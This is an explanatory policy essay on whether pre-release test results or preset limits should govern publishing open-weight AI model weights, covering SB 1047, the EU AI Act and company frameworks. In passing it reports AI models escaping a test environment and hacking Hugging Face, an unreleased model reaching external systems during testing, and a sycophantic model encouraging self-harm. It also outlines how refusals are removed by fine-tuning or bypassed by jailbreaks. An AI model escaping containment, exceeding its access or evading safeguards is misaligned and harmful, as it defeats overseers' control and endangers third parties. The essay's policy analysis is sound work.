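# Testing AI models before publishing their weights: can test results set the release standard?

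## What changes when a model's weights are published

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta and OpenAI have all published open-weight models. Other models are closed. Customers use Anthropic's Claude, for example, through an app or a programming interface, without getting a copy of the model. Both kinds of developer commonly test their models for dangerous abilities before release. The tests matter more for an open-weight model, because its developer cannot take it back if the tests missed something. Companies, governments and researchers disagree about whether test results should help set the standard for release or whether the standard should be fixed before testing starts.

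### Weights, training and safeguards

A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, through a long series of calculations that depend on numbers called parameters, or weights. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which reviewed open-weight models in 2024 under a presidential order, describes weights as values that a model learns from numerous examples during training. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, and most of what that money buys is in the file of weights. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model.

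Most developers who publish a model's weights keep back the training code and data, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. People often call such models "open source" anyway. Outsiders can still run and change the model, which is what matters for safety.

Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text, which gives it most of its knowledge. All later training is called post-training. Developers use it to turn the raw model into a usable assistant, to strengthen its reasoning through reinforcement learning (which rewards successful attempts), and to teach it to decline certain requests. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually with far less data and computing power than the original training took. A hospital might fine-tune a model on medical notes, and someone else might use the same technique to train the model to stop refusing requests. NTIA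 lists other alterations that need no new data, including storing the weights at lower precision so that the model runs on cheaper machines, and merging several models into one.

Whether a safeguard against harmful use survives publication depends on where it is implemented. Filters that screen requests and answers, identity checks on customers, and staff who watch accounts for abuse are all part of the service around a model, which a downloaded copy doesn't include. A developer can ship a filter with the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can trivially disable it. Trained refusals are part of the weights, so a downloaded copy includes them, but fine-tuning can remove them.

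Pre-release evaluation means testing a model's capabilities and safeguards before making it available. Evaluators might ask the model questions about pathogens, or give it tasks on a practice computer network, and score the results. A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability, or that it has the ability but refused to use it. Either explanation is somewhat reassuring for a hosted model, but a refusal is very little reassurance for an open-weight model, so developers have begun to test versions with the refusals removed. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes how the company did this before publishing its Inkling models. The company ran its own evaluations, gave four outside organisations early access, and then repeated the tests for dangerous abilities on variants it had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests.

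### A flaw found a week after launch

Suppose a developer launches a model, and a week later an outside researcher reports that it will write working attack code for a common brand of router if the request is framed as a puzzle about a fictional company, which gets past the model's refusals. The pre-release evaluation missed this because no tester tried that phrasing.

A developer that hosts the model can respond the same afternoon. It can search its records for earlier requests of the same form, identify the customers who made them, and suspend their accounts. It can also fix the vulnerability, for instance by training a classifier, a separate model that screens incoming requests and blocks the ones that match. Every request passes through the developer's servers, so the fix reaches every user at once. If the fix fails, the developer can withdraw the model or restore the previous version.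 The developer can't recall attack code that somebody obtained during the first week, but it can stop users from getting more from the model.

Companies that kept a model's weights private have withdrawn or changed the model after release. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found it excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version, as Casper and colleagues recount. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic understood the reason to be a reported way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived on June 12, and the company could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. It protested that the reported bypass was narrow and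 exposed nothing that other public models could not do. On June 30 the company announced, in a notice that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced, that the government had lifted the controls and that access would begin to return the next day. Fable 5 came back with a new classifier aimed at the reported technique, and Anthropic now sends requests that the safeguards block to a different model. Whether or not the recall was warranted, it was possible, even for a model that the company had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

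If the same flaw is found in a model whose weights have been published, the developer has no records to search and no accounts to suspend, because the model runs on other people's machines. The developer can publish a corrected version, but such a fix works only where people choose to adopt it, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a document from the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.ai. Careful users will switch to the corrected version, but somebody who wants the attack code has every reason to keep the old file.

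Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down after its weights are published, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a significant barrier to casual misuse. Removal does not affect copies that people have already stored or posted elsewhere, and there may be many. Casper and colleagues put Hugging Face downloads of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b at more than three million a month. In some cases there is no central page to remove. The French company Mistral AI published its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that NTIA describes as designed so that no single party can control it.

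Copies of the model also change. Within a week, other developers may have fine-tuned it, compressed it and built it into products, and each of those versions can carry the original's flaw under a new name. Some changes are malicious, such as removing safeguards. Tse and colleagues stress that unskilled users do not need to know how to do this, because a skilled team can do it once and post the result for everyone. A hosted model stays the same as the version evaluators tested until the developer changes it. Once weights are published, the versions people use can differ from the tested one on the first day, and the differences can grow for years. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model*, a 2026 proposal for graded access to AI, concludes that the question is now whether anyone can still control what is developed from the released model, rather than whether that model is safe.

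Publishing a model's weights does not make every user equally able to run or modify it. The largest models need data-centre hardware, and NTIA treats this as relevant to how well legal measures such as takedown requests can work. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the very largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced actors, because serving and fine-tuning them takes money and skill. A closed model's weights can also be stolen, which would give the thief much the same thing as a downloader has, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025.

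A developer can publish a closed model's weights later, but cannot take them back once they are published. This difference would settle the matter in favour of waiting if waiting had no drawbacks.

### Why developers publish weights

Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders check a developer's claims by looking inside the model instead of only sending it questions. Thinking Machines argues that researchers learned much of what they know about the weakness of trained refusals only because they had open weights to study. One such finding is that a single direction in a model's internal activity can control whether it refuses. Open weights also let researchers without a large company's budget repeat and extend work on strong models. When DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, independent groups could do safety research on a system close to the best then available.

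Publishing weights also benefits users. A hospital or bank can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending confidential data to a third party, and a team with a poor internet connection can run one offline. Developers can adapt a model to a language or profession that the large companies neglect. Openness also spreads power over the technology. NTIA credits open models with shifting control of the market away from a few large developers, and Thinking Machines worries that without strong open models, the expertise to train and deploy AI will be concentrated in a few laboratories.

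Willison, in *Open letters about AI development*, reports that 235 companies signed an open letter organised by Microsoft and dated July 24, 2026, and reads it as an attempt to head off US restrictions. The letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, argues that defenders need models as capable as those their attackers use. It also concedes that developers cannot control weights after releasing them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

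The benefits of publishing a model's weights and the developer's loss of control largely have the same cause. The developer cannot see what the model is doing, which keeps a hospital's data private but also hides an attacker. It is therefore hard to find a way of publishing that keeps all the benefits and removes the risk. Whether publishing is worth the risk depends on how dangerous the model is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that the benefits may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to do serious harm, and few people argue about those. The argument is about the strongest open models, which are no longer far behind the closed ones. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that they trail the best closed models by four to seven months in cyber capabilities.

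### The parts of a release standard

Any standard for publishing weights has to settle what to measure, where the limits lie, and what happens when a model crosses them. DeepSeek's December 2026 policy covers all three. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company measures a model's abilities separately in several areas of risk, including cyberattacks and chemical and biological threats, and tests candidates for open release without the safeguards of its online service. It sets the limits by comparison with other models. DeepSeek can publish a model that is less capable in an area than the strongest existing open-weight model. A model at or above that level needs further analysis, mitigation and approval. If a model reaches the global frontier, DeepSeek keeps the weights private unless it has documented a sufficient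 safety margin between the model and the company's red lines.

People can fix or leave open each of these parts, and that gives three quite different cases.

1. **A rule that needs no test of the model.** The limit rests on something anyone can establish without running the model, such as its size or the computing power that went into training it. NTIA used a line of this kind when it gave models with fewer than 10 billion parameters as an example of what fell outside its review, although it was marking out a subject and not deciding what developers may publish. Such a rule is hard to fudge. It is also crude, because a parameter count is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

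2. **A preset limit that a test applies.** Somebody writes down the measure, the limit and the consequence in advance, and the test only determines on which side of the limit the model falls. DeepSeek's policy is mostly of this kind, as are the capability thresholds in other companies' safety policies. The word "mostly" is needed because the comparison models will change over time, and because somebody at DeepSeek has to judge what margin is sufficient.

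3. **A limit that people revise after seeing results.** Thinking Machines proposes to choose, at each step, the most open form of release that the evidence supports, and to let each release inform the next. It says plainly that this is not yet a complete release standard: it has still to work out what evidence would justify moving a step further and what should halt progress. Tse and colleagues combine preset red lines with regular review, and suggest that safety work by the wider community might allow thresholds for open models to rise over time.

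The preset limit and the rule without a test are both fixed standards, because neither depends on how the model performs. The revisable limit is a result-based standard. A developer can revise it between models to apply what it has learned, but if it does so after seeing the scores of the model it is about to publish, the limit may not constrain the release at all.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a survey of open-weight AI in the European Union, the United States, China and Britain, found no commonly adopted standard for when or how developers should release advanced models openly. Hardly anyone proposes to publish the most capable models untested, so the dispute is over how far to rely on preset and revisable limits when nobody can recall the weights. If a test misjudges a hosted model, the developer can act once someone notices, but a mistake about a published model is permanent. Both kinds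 of limit therefore depend on the test having captured what the model and other people's later versions of it will be able to do. A revisable limit also depends on the judgement of whoever revises it, who is often the developer that wants to publish. A limit set before testing is partly a guess, because the evidence that would justify holding a model back may appear only after its release. As NTIA noted in 2024, most research on the capabilities of these models uses ones that are already public.

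## Standards fixed before a model is tested

California and the European Union both based their rules for advanced models on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. This measure is practical for lawmakers because, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), it rises with both the number of parameters and the amount of training data, and developers can estimate it fairly easily, even before training begins. Both jurisdictions use the compute figure to determine which developers have to test their models and answer for the risks, not to ban the publication of large models.

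### California's SB 1047

The California Legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) at the end of August 2024. It applied to "covered models", which until 2027 meant models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. From 2027 a state agency was to reset the compute threshold every year, but the $100 million threshold stayed in the statute, adjusted only for inflation. If computing became much cheaper, a model could exceed the agency's compute threshold and still fall outside the law because its training had cost too little.

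Under a separate limit for fine-tuning, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million, created a new covered model and took on a developer's duties. The original developer also had to consider the risks of "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies and some lighter modifications.

Under a literal reading, the bill's definition of a derivative included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. A copy that somebody retrained for $500 to stop refusing requests was therefore neither a covered model nor a derivative. But before training the original model, its developer had to write a safety protocol explaining how its tests would assess the risks of later modifications, which the bill defined to include removing safeguards.

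Before releasing a covered model, a developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer also had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It could not release the model if there was an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm.

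The bill set exact compute limits but no score at which a risk became unreasonable and so barred release. If the state's Attorney General sued, a court would weigh factors such as the quality of the developer's protocol and how it compared with the protocols of developers with similarly powerful models. Developers also had to be able to shut down the copies of a model they controlled. Open-weight developers did not have to shut down copies held by others, which would have been impossible, so preventing harm from their models depended almost entirely on the decision whether to release them.

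Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. His main complaint in the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) was that the bill selected models by cost and compute instead of by actual risk. He argued that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be at least as dangerous as the ones the bill covered. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict rules to even the most basic functions of a large system. Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules that were based on empirical evidence and kept pace with the technology.

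The point about small models is a good one, but the point about settings is harder to apply to published weights, because the developer does not know where people will use them. The demand for evidence is odd in one respect, because the bill would have produced some by requiring the largest developers to test their models and keep the results. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz remarked in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill mostly required developers to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it.

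### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, sets a compute threshold a tenth of California's and has no cost condition. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of July 2026, the Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Such a model counts as posing "systemic risk". Its provider, usually the company that developed it and put it on the EU market, must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

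A provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. According to the guidelines, it cannot rely on safeguards to show this, because they do not remove the model's underlying ability. The Commission can also designate a model below the compute figure. That figure is a fixed proxy for "most advanced" ability, a level the Commission expects to rise over time.

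Publishing a model's weights exempts its provider from some obligations only if training used fewer than 10²⁵ operations. The provider of a smaller model under a free and open-source licence does not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities or supply it to companies that build on the model, and a provider outside the EU does not have to appoint a representative there. The licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. The European Commission rules out licences that forbid commercial use or require extra permission above a certain number of users. Exempt providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that every obligation applies to models with systemic risk, whether or not they are open.

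The Act has no separate test for whether a company may publish a model's weights. Providers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce the risks throughout each model's lifecycle. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2, 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. An order restricting access would not affect copies that Europeans had already downloaded.

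Under the guidelines, someone who modifies another provider's model also becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used for the original. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. The Commission reasons that a change this large will probably alter the model's risks in ways the first provider could not have foreseen. It concedes that few modifications are currently this large.

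Suppose a company publishes a model that took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and $150 million to train. A second company trains it further with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of $60 million. This exceeds both SB 1047's threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ and the EU's threshold of a third of the original compute, here 4 × 10²⁵, so the second company is responsible for the modified model under either set of rules. Then somebody spends $500 on fine-tuning the model to comply with harmful requests. That person is not a developer under SB 1047 and would not meet the EU's compute criterion either. The Commission uses compute as an indicator of whether a modification significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Removing refusals might well do so, but it takes so little compute that the indicator would miss it.

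### What companies commit to in advance

Companies have mostly tied their own commitments to capability thresholds, stated levels of dangerous ability at which a developer must restrict release or add protection. These thresholds apply no matter how little compute the developer used to train the model.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cyber, and AI self-improvement. According to the analysis *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, if a model reaches High in biology and chemistry or in cyber, OpenAI must apply security controls and, before outsiders can use the model, safeguards against misuse.

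OpenAI applied these levels to published weights when it released gpt-oss in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company checked whether the larger model stayed below High even after OpenAI had retrained it for harmful ability. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the testing and concluded that it did. OpenAI also considered whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models, and decided that it would not. If the retrained version had reached High, OpenAI would have needed misuse safeguards that still worked after an attacker had changed the weights, so in practice OpenAI seems unable to publish a model that reaches High.

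Much of this remains OpenAI's own judgement. The company calls the thresholds it tests against "indicative" and aims to cover a "reasonable range" of the ways an attacker might modify the model. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that the advisory group only makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided overall risk does not increase.

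OpenAI can also change which dangers it tracks. In the April 2025 version it dropped persuasion, saying the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* calls this argument "entirely unpersuasive". According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the company had not yet specified how it would respond to the Critical level. That gap began to matter in August 2026, when OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began preparing another version of the framework, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports.

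Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* instead bases its thresholds for weapons on uplift, meaning how much a model would help somebody carry out a scenario that Meta considers potentially catastrophic. Meta commits to taking a set of measures, set out in advance, if a model reaches the critical threshold and the company cannot mitigate the risk. Meta published this version in April 2026 and promises to review it at least once a year. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta describes it as more rigorous than its predecessor.

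The condition about mitigation matters for open models because Meta can monitor accounts only on a model it hosts. The same ability could therefore be acceptable in Meta's own app but unacceptable in a model whose weights are published. Meta decides which scenarios to include, when a contribution to one of them is "substantial", and whether a mitigation is good enough.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that Meta wanted to keep parts of its new models proprietary and to make sure that open versions did not add new levels of safety risk. Meta could interpret that aim strictly or loosely. DeepSeek's policy sets separate conditions for publishing weights, which gives outsiders more to hold the company to.

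### Why fix the rule first

The best reason to fix a rule early is that the people writing it do not yet know how it will affect them. Suppose a developer decides to withhold the weights of any model that scores above 50% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and its new model scores 53%. By now the developer has paid for the training and announced a release date, and a competitor may have just published a similar model. Staff look at the test again and find that several questions were ambiguous and that others had answers in ordinary textbooks. They may be right. But they probably would not have looked for these faults if the model had scored 47%, so their corrections will tend to favor release. Staff have much less to gain from looking for reasons to change the limit if nobody can change it for this model.

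To get this protection, a developer has to fix the limit, how it will measure the model against it, and what it will do about the result. Otherwise, it could leave the limit at 50% and still get the answer it wanted by changing how it grades the test or leaving out the version of the model that did best. OpenAI did not meet the last requirement because it left its response to Critical unspecified.

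Companies can face strong pressure to publish a model's weights. In August 2026 Meta announced plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again as Zuckerberg media blitz emphasizes* (2026) describes an essay in which Mark Zuckerberg presented Meta's open models as critical to challenging the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot, and urged Washington to support American efforts. Meta may find nothing alarming in the model, but a company that has publicly tied a release to national competition would find it awkward to conclude, after testing, that its standard should have been stricter.

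An early rule is also easier to plan around. The EU guidelines tell developers to estimate their compute before the main training run and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross 10²⁵ operations. At that stage a developer can still train a smaller model, leave hazardous material out of the training data, or decide to host the model instead of publishing its weights. Capability thresholds give less warning, because nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists, but the developer at least knows which abilities to watch for.

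Outsiders can hold a developer only to what it has written down. SB 1047 would have required developers to state their commitments objectively and in enough detail for a third party to easily tell whether they had kept them, and to undergo an independent audit every year from 2026. Compute is easier for outsiders to check when the model is open, because anyone can count the parameters in a published file, though the amount of training data is harder to establish.

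These arguments would apply to a company acting alone. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel make a case for rules that developers share. They argue that decisions to publish open-weight models now rest "solely on the judgment of their developers". Their main example is OpenAI's gpt-oss. OpenAI delayed the release for more safety testing, then concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than existing ones. Özcan and colleagues grant that this may seem sensible but object that OpenAI used internal rules and a moving point of comparison, with no external oversight. OpenAI took feedback from outside experts, but they had no power to stop the release. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations.

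One company's commitment doesn't bind its competitors. If a careful developer holds back a model and a less careful one publishes its equal a month later, the first developer has lost users and delayed the risk to the public by only a month. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements in response to this situation, which also weakens its commitment. Özcan and colleagues want developers and policymakers everywhere to accept tiered standards, with stricter conditions for more capable systems. The word "solely" has become too strong for Europe since the Commission gained its enforcement powers, but even there developers have no common limit for deciding when they may publish.

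### Where fixed limits fail

Compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. The Commission calls it "an imperfect proxy" and uses it because it has found nothing better that is as simple to check. For example, OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so the run used no more than about 7.5 × 10²⁴ operations, and probably far fewer, since chips seldom run at full speed. On this estimate, the model falls below the EU's threshold and uses less than a tenth of the compute in California's. Yet it came close to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's stronger hosted models at the time, on tests of coding and tool use, and OpenAI thought it capable enough to justify a precautionary test in which the company retrained it to do harm.

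This is partly because post-training can add a lot of ability for a small share of the original compute, and both the developer and people who download the model can do it. A compute limit therefore works better for initially deciding which developers must test than for deciding what they may publish. If the limit catches a large but harmless model, the developer runs some unnecessary tests. Missing a small but dangerous one is more serious. The EU's power to designate smaller models exists for such cases, but the Commission has to notice the model first, and with an open-weight model it may do so only after the weights are public.

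Capability thresholds avoid this problem, but whoever writes them has to guess in advance which dangers will matter. SB 1047 listed weapons capable of mass casualties, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and serious crimes by AI systems acting with little human oversight. It also added "other grave harms" of comparable severity. That clause covers dangers nobody thought of, but a developer reading it before training would learn very little about what to test.

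A rule can also apply too late to prevent an incident during testing. In August 2026, OpenAI announced tighter controls on sandboxing, network access and permissions after an incident in which, according to eWeek, an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. No rule about release would have prevented the incident, because OpenAI had not released the model. SB 1047's ban on using a model that posed an unreasonable risk would not have prevented it either, because the ban exempted use exclusively for training or reasonable evaluation.

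Even a well-chosen threshold depends on the accuracy of the test. AI Lab Watch, the newsletter that published the analysis of OpenAI's framework, quotes the company as treating any one-time measurement of a frontier model's abilities as a lower bound. If that is right, a developer needs to set its limit below the point where a model becomes dangerous. Someone has to guess how far below before seeing the evidence.

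Fixed rules therefore need occasional revision, and how well they prevent special pleading depends on who revises them and what the revisers know. A company that amends its framework while training its next model may already have early results, which can influence the new limit even if it is set before the official test. SB 1047 would have given the task of revision to a state agency, to be done annually, and the AI Act gives it to the Commission. An outside body has less at stake in any particular model, but it can be slow. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported on an internal note that made a review of the compute threshold one of the Commission's priorities for the year and gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. In late July the threshold was still 10²⁵ operations, unchanged since the Act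 became law two years earlier.

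## The case for letting test results set the standard

If even a well-chosen threshold has to change as people learn more, one option is to adjust it using test results. The argument for this has three premises. First, nobody knows how dangerous a model is before it exists. Second, a limit strict enough to be safe without that knowledge would also keep many harmless and useful models from the public. Third, an ability that is dangerous today may be less so in a year, because defences improve. If all three are true, a rule written before testing will often be wrong, and whoever applies it should correct it using the test results.

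### The premises and the objections to them

How dangerous a model is depends partly on things outside it. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall reports that Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, thinks much of the danger lies in the "harness", the software that lets a model open files, run code and act on its own. A better harness can make an old model more dangerous without changing its weights, and nobody setting a limit before training knows what harnesses people will build.

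But ignorance is as good a reason to hold a model back as to publish it, and a developer that learns by publishing weights can apply what it learns only to its next model.

Supporters of the evidence-led approach can reply that the lesson could come from a closed model instead of an open release. The strongest closed models are still ahead of the open ones, so misuse of a hosted model can serve as a warning about the open model that will match it. This warning is useful but limited. Hosted models have filters and account monitoring, so the misuse seen on them will understate what people would do without those safeguards. The warning also comes only a few months ahead, because the best open models trail by only that long.

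A recent attack illustrates the premise about lost benefits. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face. According to the Daily Signal (2026), Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions on the internet over about four days. Hall recounts that when Hugging Face investigated, commercial American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model instead. A blanket ban on strong open models would have deprived Hugging Face of that tool.

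A hosted model with fewer restrictions for vetted defenders might have done the same job. Foerster says some providers already offer special access for defensive research, although academics who study offensive capabilities find it much harder to get. The example therefore shows that refusals can hurt defenders, but not that publishing weights is the only remedy.

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers is unlikely to stop malicious actors elsewhere from getting comparable models. He may well be right, but his objection applies equally to a limit that follows test results and to one fixed in advance.

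The premise about defences is the most distinctive part of the case, because a fixed capability threshold ignores them. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. The company gave a small group of trusted organisations early access so that they could prepare. If software companies repair most of those flaws within a year, an open model that later matches Mythos Preview's score on a test of hacking skill will find fewer flaws to exploit.

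This works only to the extent that people install the repairs. Hospitals and small businesses run old equipment for years, and some of it no longer receives updates. Defending against biological threats is harder still, because a vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute than a software patch. Outsiders can also keep fine-tuning the published weights and building better harnesses for them, so a developer has to judge whether defences will improve faster than the model does.

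Even if all three premises hold, they support only revising the standard from time to time, not revising it for a model whose scores the developer has already seen, when the developer can choose a limit that the model passes. Yet it would be foolish to ignore a danger that testing uncovered merely because nobody had listed it beforehand. A developer could therefore use results to tighten the limit for the model being tested, but loosen it only for later models. This would sometimes delay a harmless model because of a badly drawn limit, but that is a smaller mistake than publishing a dangerous one.

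### The NTIA report of 2024

The US government adopted an early version of the evidence-led approach in July 2024. President Biden had asked the Commerce Department to study open models, and the department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, concluded that there was no need "right now" to restrict them, as Fortune (2024) reported. NTIA proposed that the government collect and evaluate evidence about the risks, then act if the evidence warranted it, possibly by restricting access to weights.

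NTIA looked for marginal risk, meaning the risk that publishing weights adds to what closed models and other technologies already pose, and it set three conditions. The risk had to be greater for models with public weights than for closed models of the same class, and greater than the risk from weaker AI models and from tools such as search engines. It also had to come from future releases and add to the risk from models already in circulation, because restrictions work best on weights that nobody has published yet.

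NTIA wanted to avoid treating open models more strictly than alternatives with a similar balance of benefits and risks. It added that the existence of equally unsafe systems alone did not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

The condition about future releases becomes a problem when combined with the plan to wait for evidence, because, as NTIA warned, that evidence might appear only after the model in question was released. A government that follows the plan could therefore end up with strong evidence about models it can no longer restrict.

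NTIA recommended that the government build up its ability to monitor and evaluate models so that it could act in time. That is reasonable if the government does so before the models become dangerous. President Trump revoked the order behind the review in January 2025, less than six months after the report. The report's case against restricting the models of 2024 has held up fairly well. It is weaker for models that can find thousands of software flaws, because learning of the danger too late would do much more harm.

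### Who has to prove what

Waiting for evidence also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict a release. Researchers have argued over whether it belongs there.

In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that scientific understanding of AI risks was still limited, and that policy should rest on better research, more transparency from developers and closer monitoring of harms after deployment. They also wanted policymakers to draw up a blueprint that matched possible developments, such as a model showing a particular capability, with the responses each would justify. Such a blueprint could let people agree on a response in advance even if they disagree about whether the danger will arise.

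Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that evidence is indispensable, but that requiring too much of it before regulating leads to the systematic neglect of some risks. Harms that are new or hard to measure leave little evidence until they happen, and AI companies control much of the information that would reveal them. They also point out that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries called for more evidence in order to delay regulation. They therefore think regulation should first aim to produce evidence, through measures such as model registration, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

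The historical comparison is a reason to be wary of motives, but it does not settle whether a particular demand for evidence is reasonable. The comments that NTIA received in 2024 came from groups with different motives. Meta, Microsoft and the US Chamber of Commerce urged it to focus on marginal risk. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, wrote that the available evidence did not support government restrictions. But the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which works on biological threats and does not sell models, also wanted marginal risk considered.

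Both papers call for developers to disclose more and for governments to learn faster. They differ mainly over what should happen while the evidence is thin, which matters a great deal for published weights. If developers may publish until somebody shows a danger, they can release the weights in every uncertain case, and nobody can recall them afterward. Requiring developers to show first that a model is safe gives them a task they can never fully complete, because no set of tests can prove that nobody will find a harmful use. Applied strictly, that rule would stop the release of models that nobody seriously worries about.

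A sensible compromise is to make the burden of proof depend on what the model can do. A developer publishing a model well below the strongest open ones should have to show little. One publishing a model near the global frontier should have to produce positive evidence of safety, not just tests that found no danger. Bommasani and colleagues' blueprint fits this well, since it would settle in advance which findings lead to which response. It also makes the standard much less result-based, because the evidence determines only which of the agreed responses applies.

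### The most open option the evidence supports

The company Thinking Machines made a version of this argument in July 2026, when it set out its principle of choosing the most open release that the evidence supports. Before each step, it asks whether the model is safe and whether the ecosystem around the model is ready.

The company asks what harmful tasks the model can complete, how accessible it is, and what happens if somebody removes the guardrails. Readiness means layers of defence outside the model: organisations should be able to patch their systems early or catch an attack in progress, and researchers should be developing tools that let AI strengthen defences on a large scale. A model that is unsuitable for publication this year could therefore become suitable next year if these defences improve.

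Defenders need capable models to build these layers, but every increase in access also lets in more people who might misuse them. Thinking Machines tries to manage this by widening access in stages:

1. Selected defenders get early access to a hosted model, so that they can find weaknesses and repair them.
2. Vetted defenders can fine-tune the model, for example into a tool that finds software flaws, and vetted safety researchers can study its internal workings.
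3. The public gets monitored access, which shows how people try to misuse the model while the developer can still respond.
4. The developer publishes the weights, if the evidence supports it.

The company does not treat this as a fixed sequence, and a model may never reach the last step.

In hosted fine-tuning, the most interesting of the intermediate forms, customers train the model on their own data while the weights stay on the provider's machines. The provider can monitor customers and cut them off. Thinking Machines accepts that this allows worse misuse than ordinary hosted access, but argues that it keeps most of the benefits of openness. The company sells such a service, Tinker, so it has a commercial reason to favor this approach. Hosted fine-tuning would be of little use to people who need to keep their data away from a provider.

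The value of a stage depends on how likely it is to reveal a danger in time. Suppose a developer sees a 2% chance that publishing its model would cause a disaster, with a loss 1,000 times as large as the extra benefit of having the weights public for one month. It thinks that hosting the model for six months first would have a 50% chance of exposing the danger if it exists. Waiting then avoids an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.5 × 1,000, or ten months of benefit, and gives up six months of benefit, so the developer should wait. If hosting has only a 20% chance of exposing the danger, waiting avoids an expected loss of four months of benefit, which is less than the six months given up.

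The second result means that the developer has chosen a stage from which it learns too little, not that the model is safe. Ordinary hosted access shows how people use the model as it is, but not what they could do with it by changing the weights. Hosted fine-tuning should reveal more, though attackers who know that the provider is watching may wait until they can download the weights.

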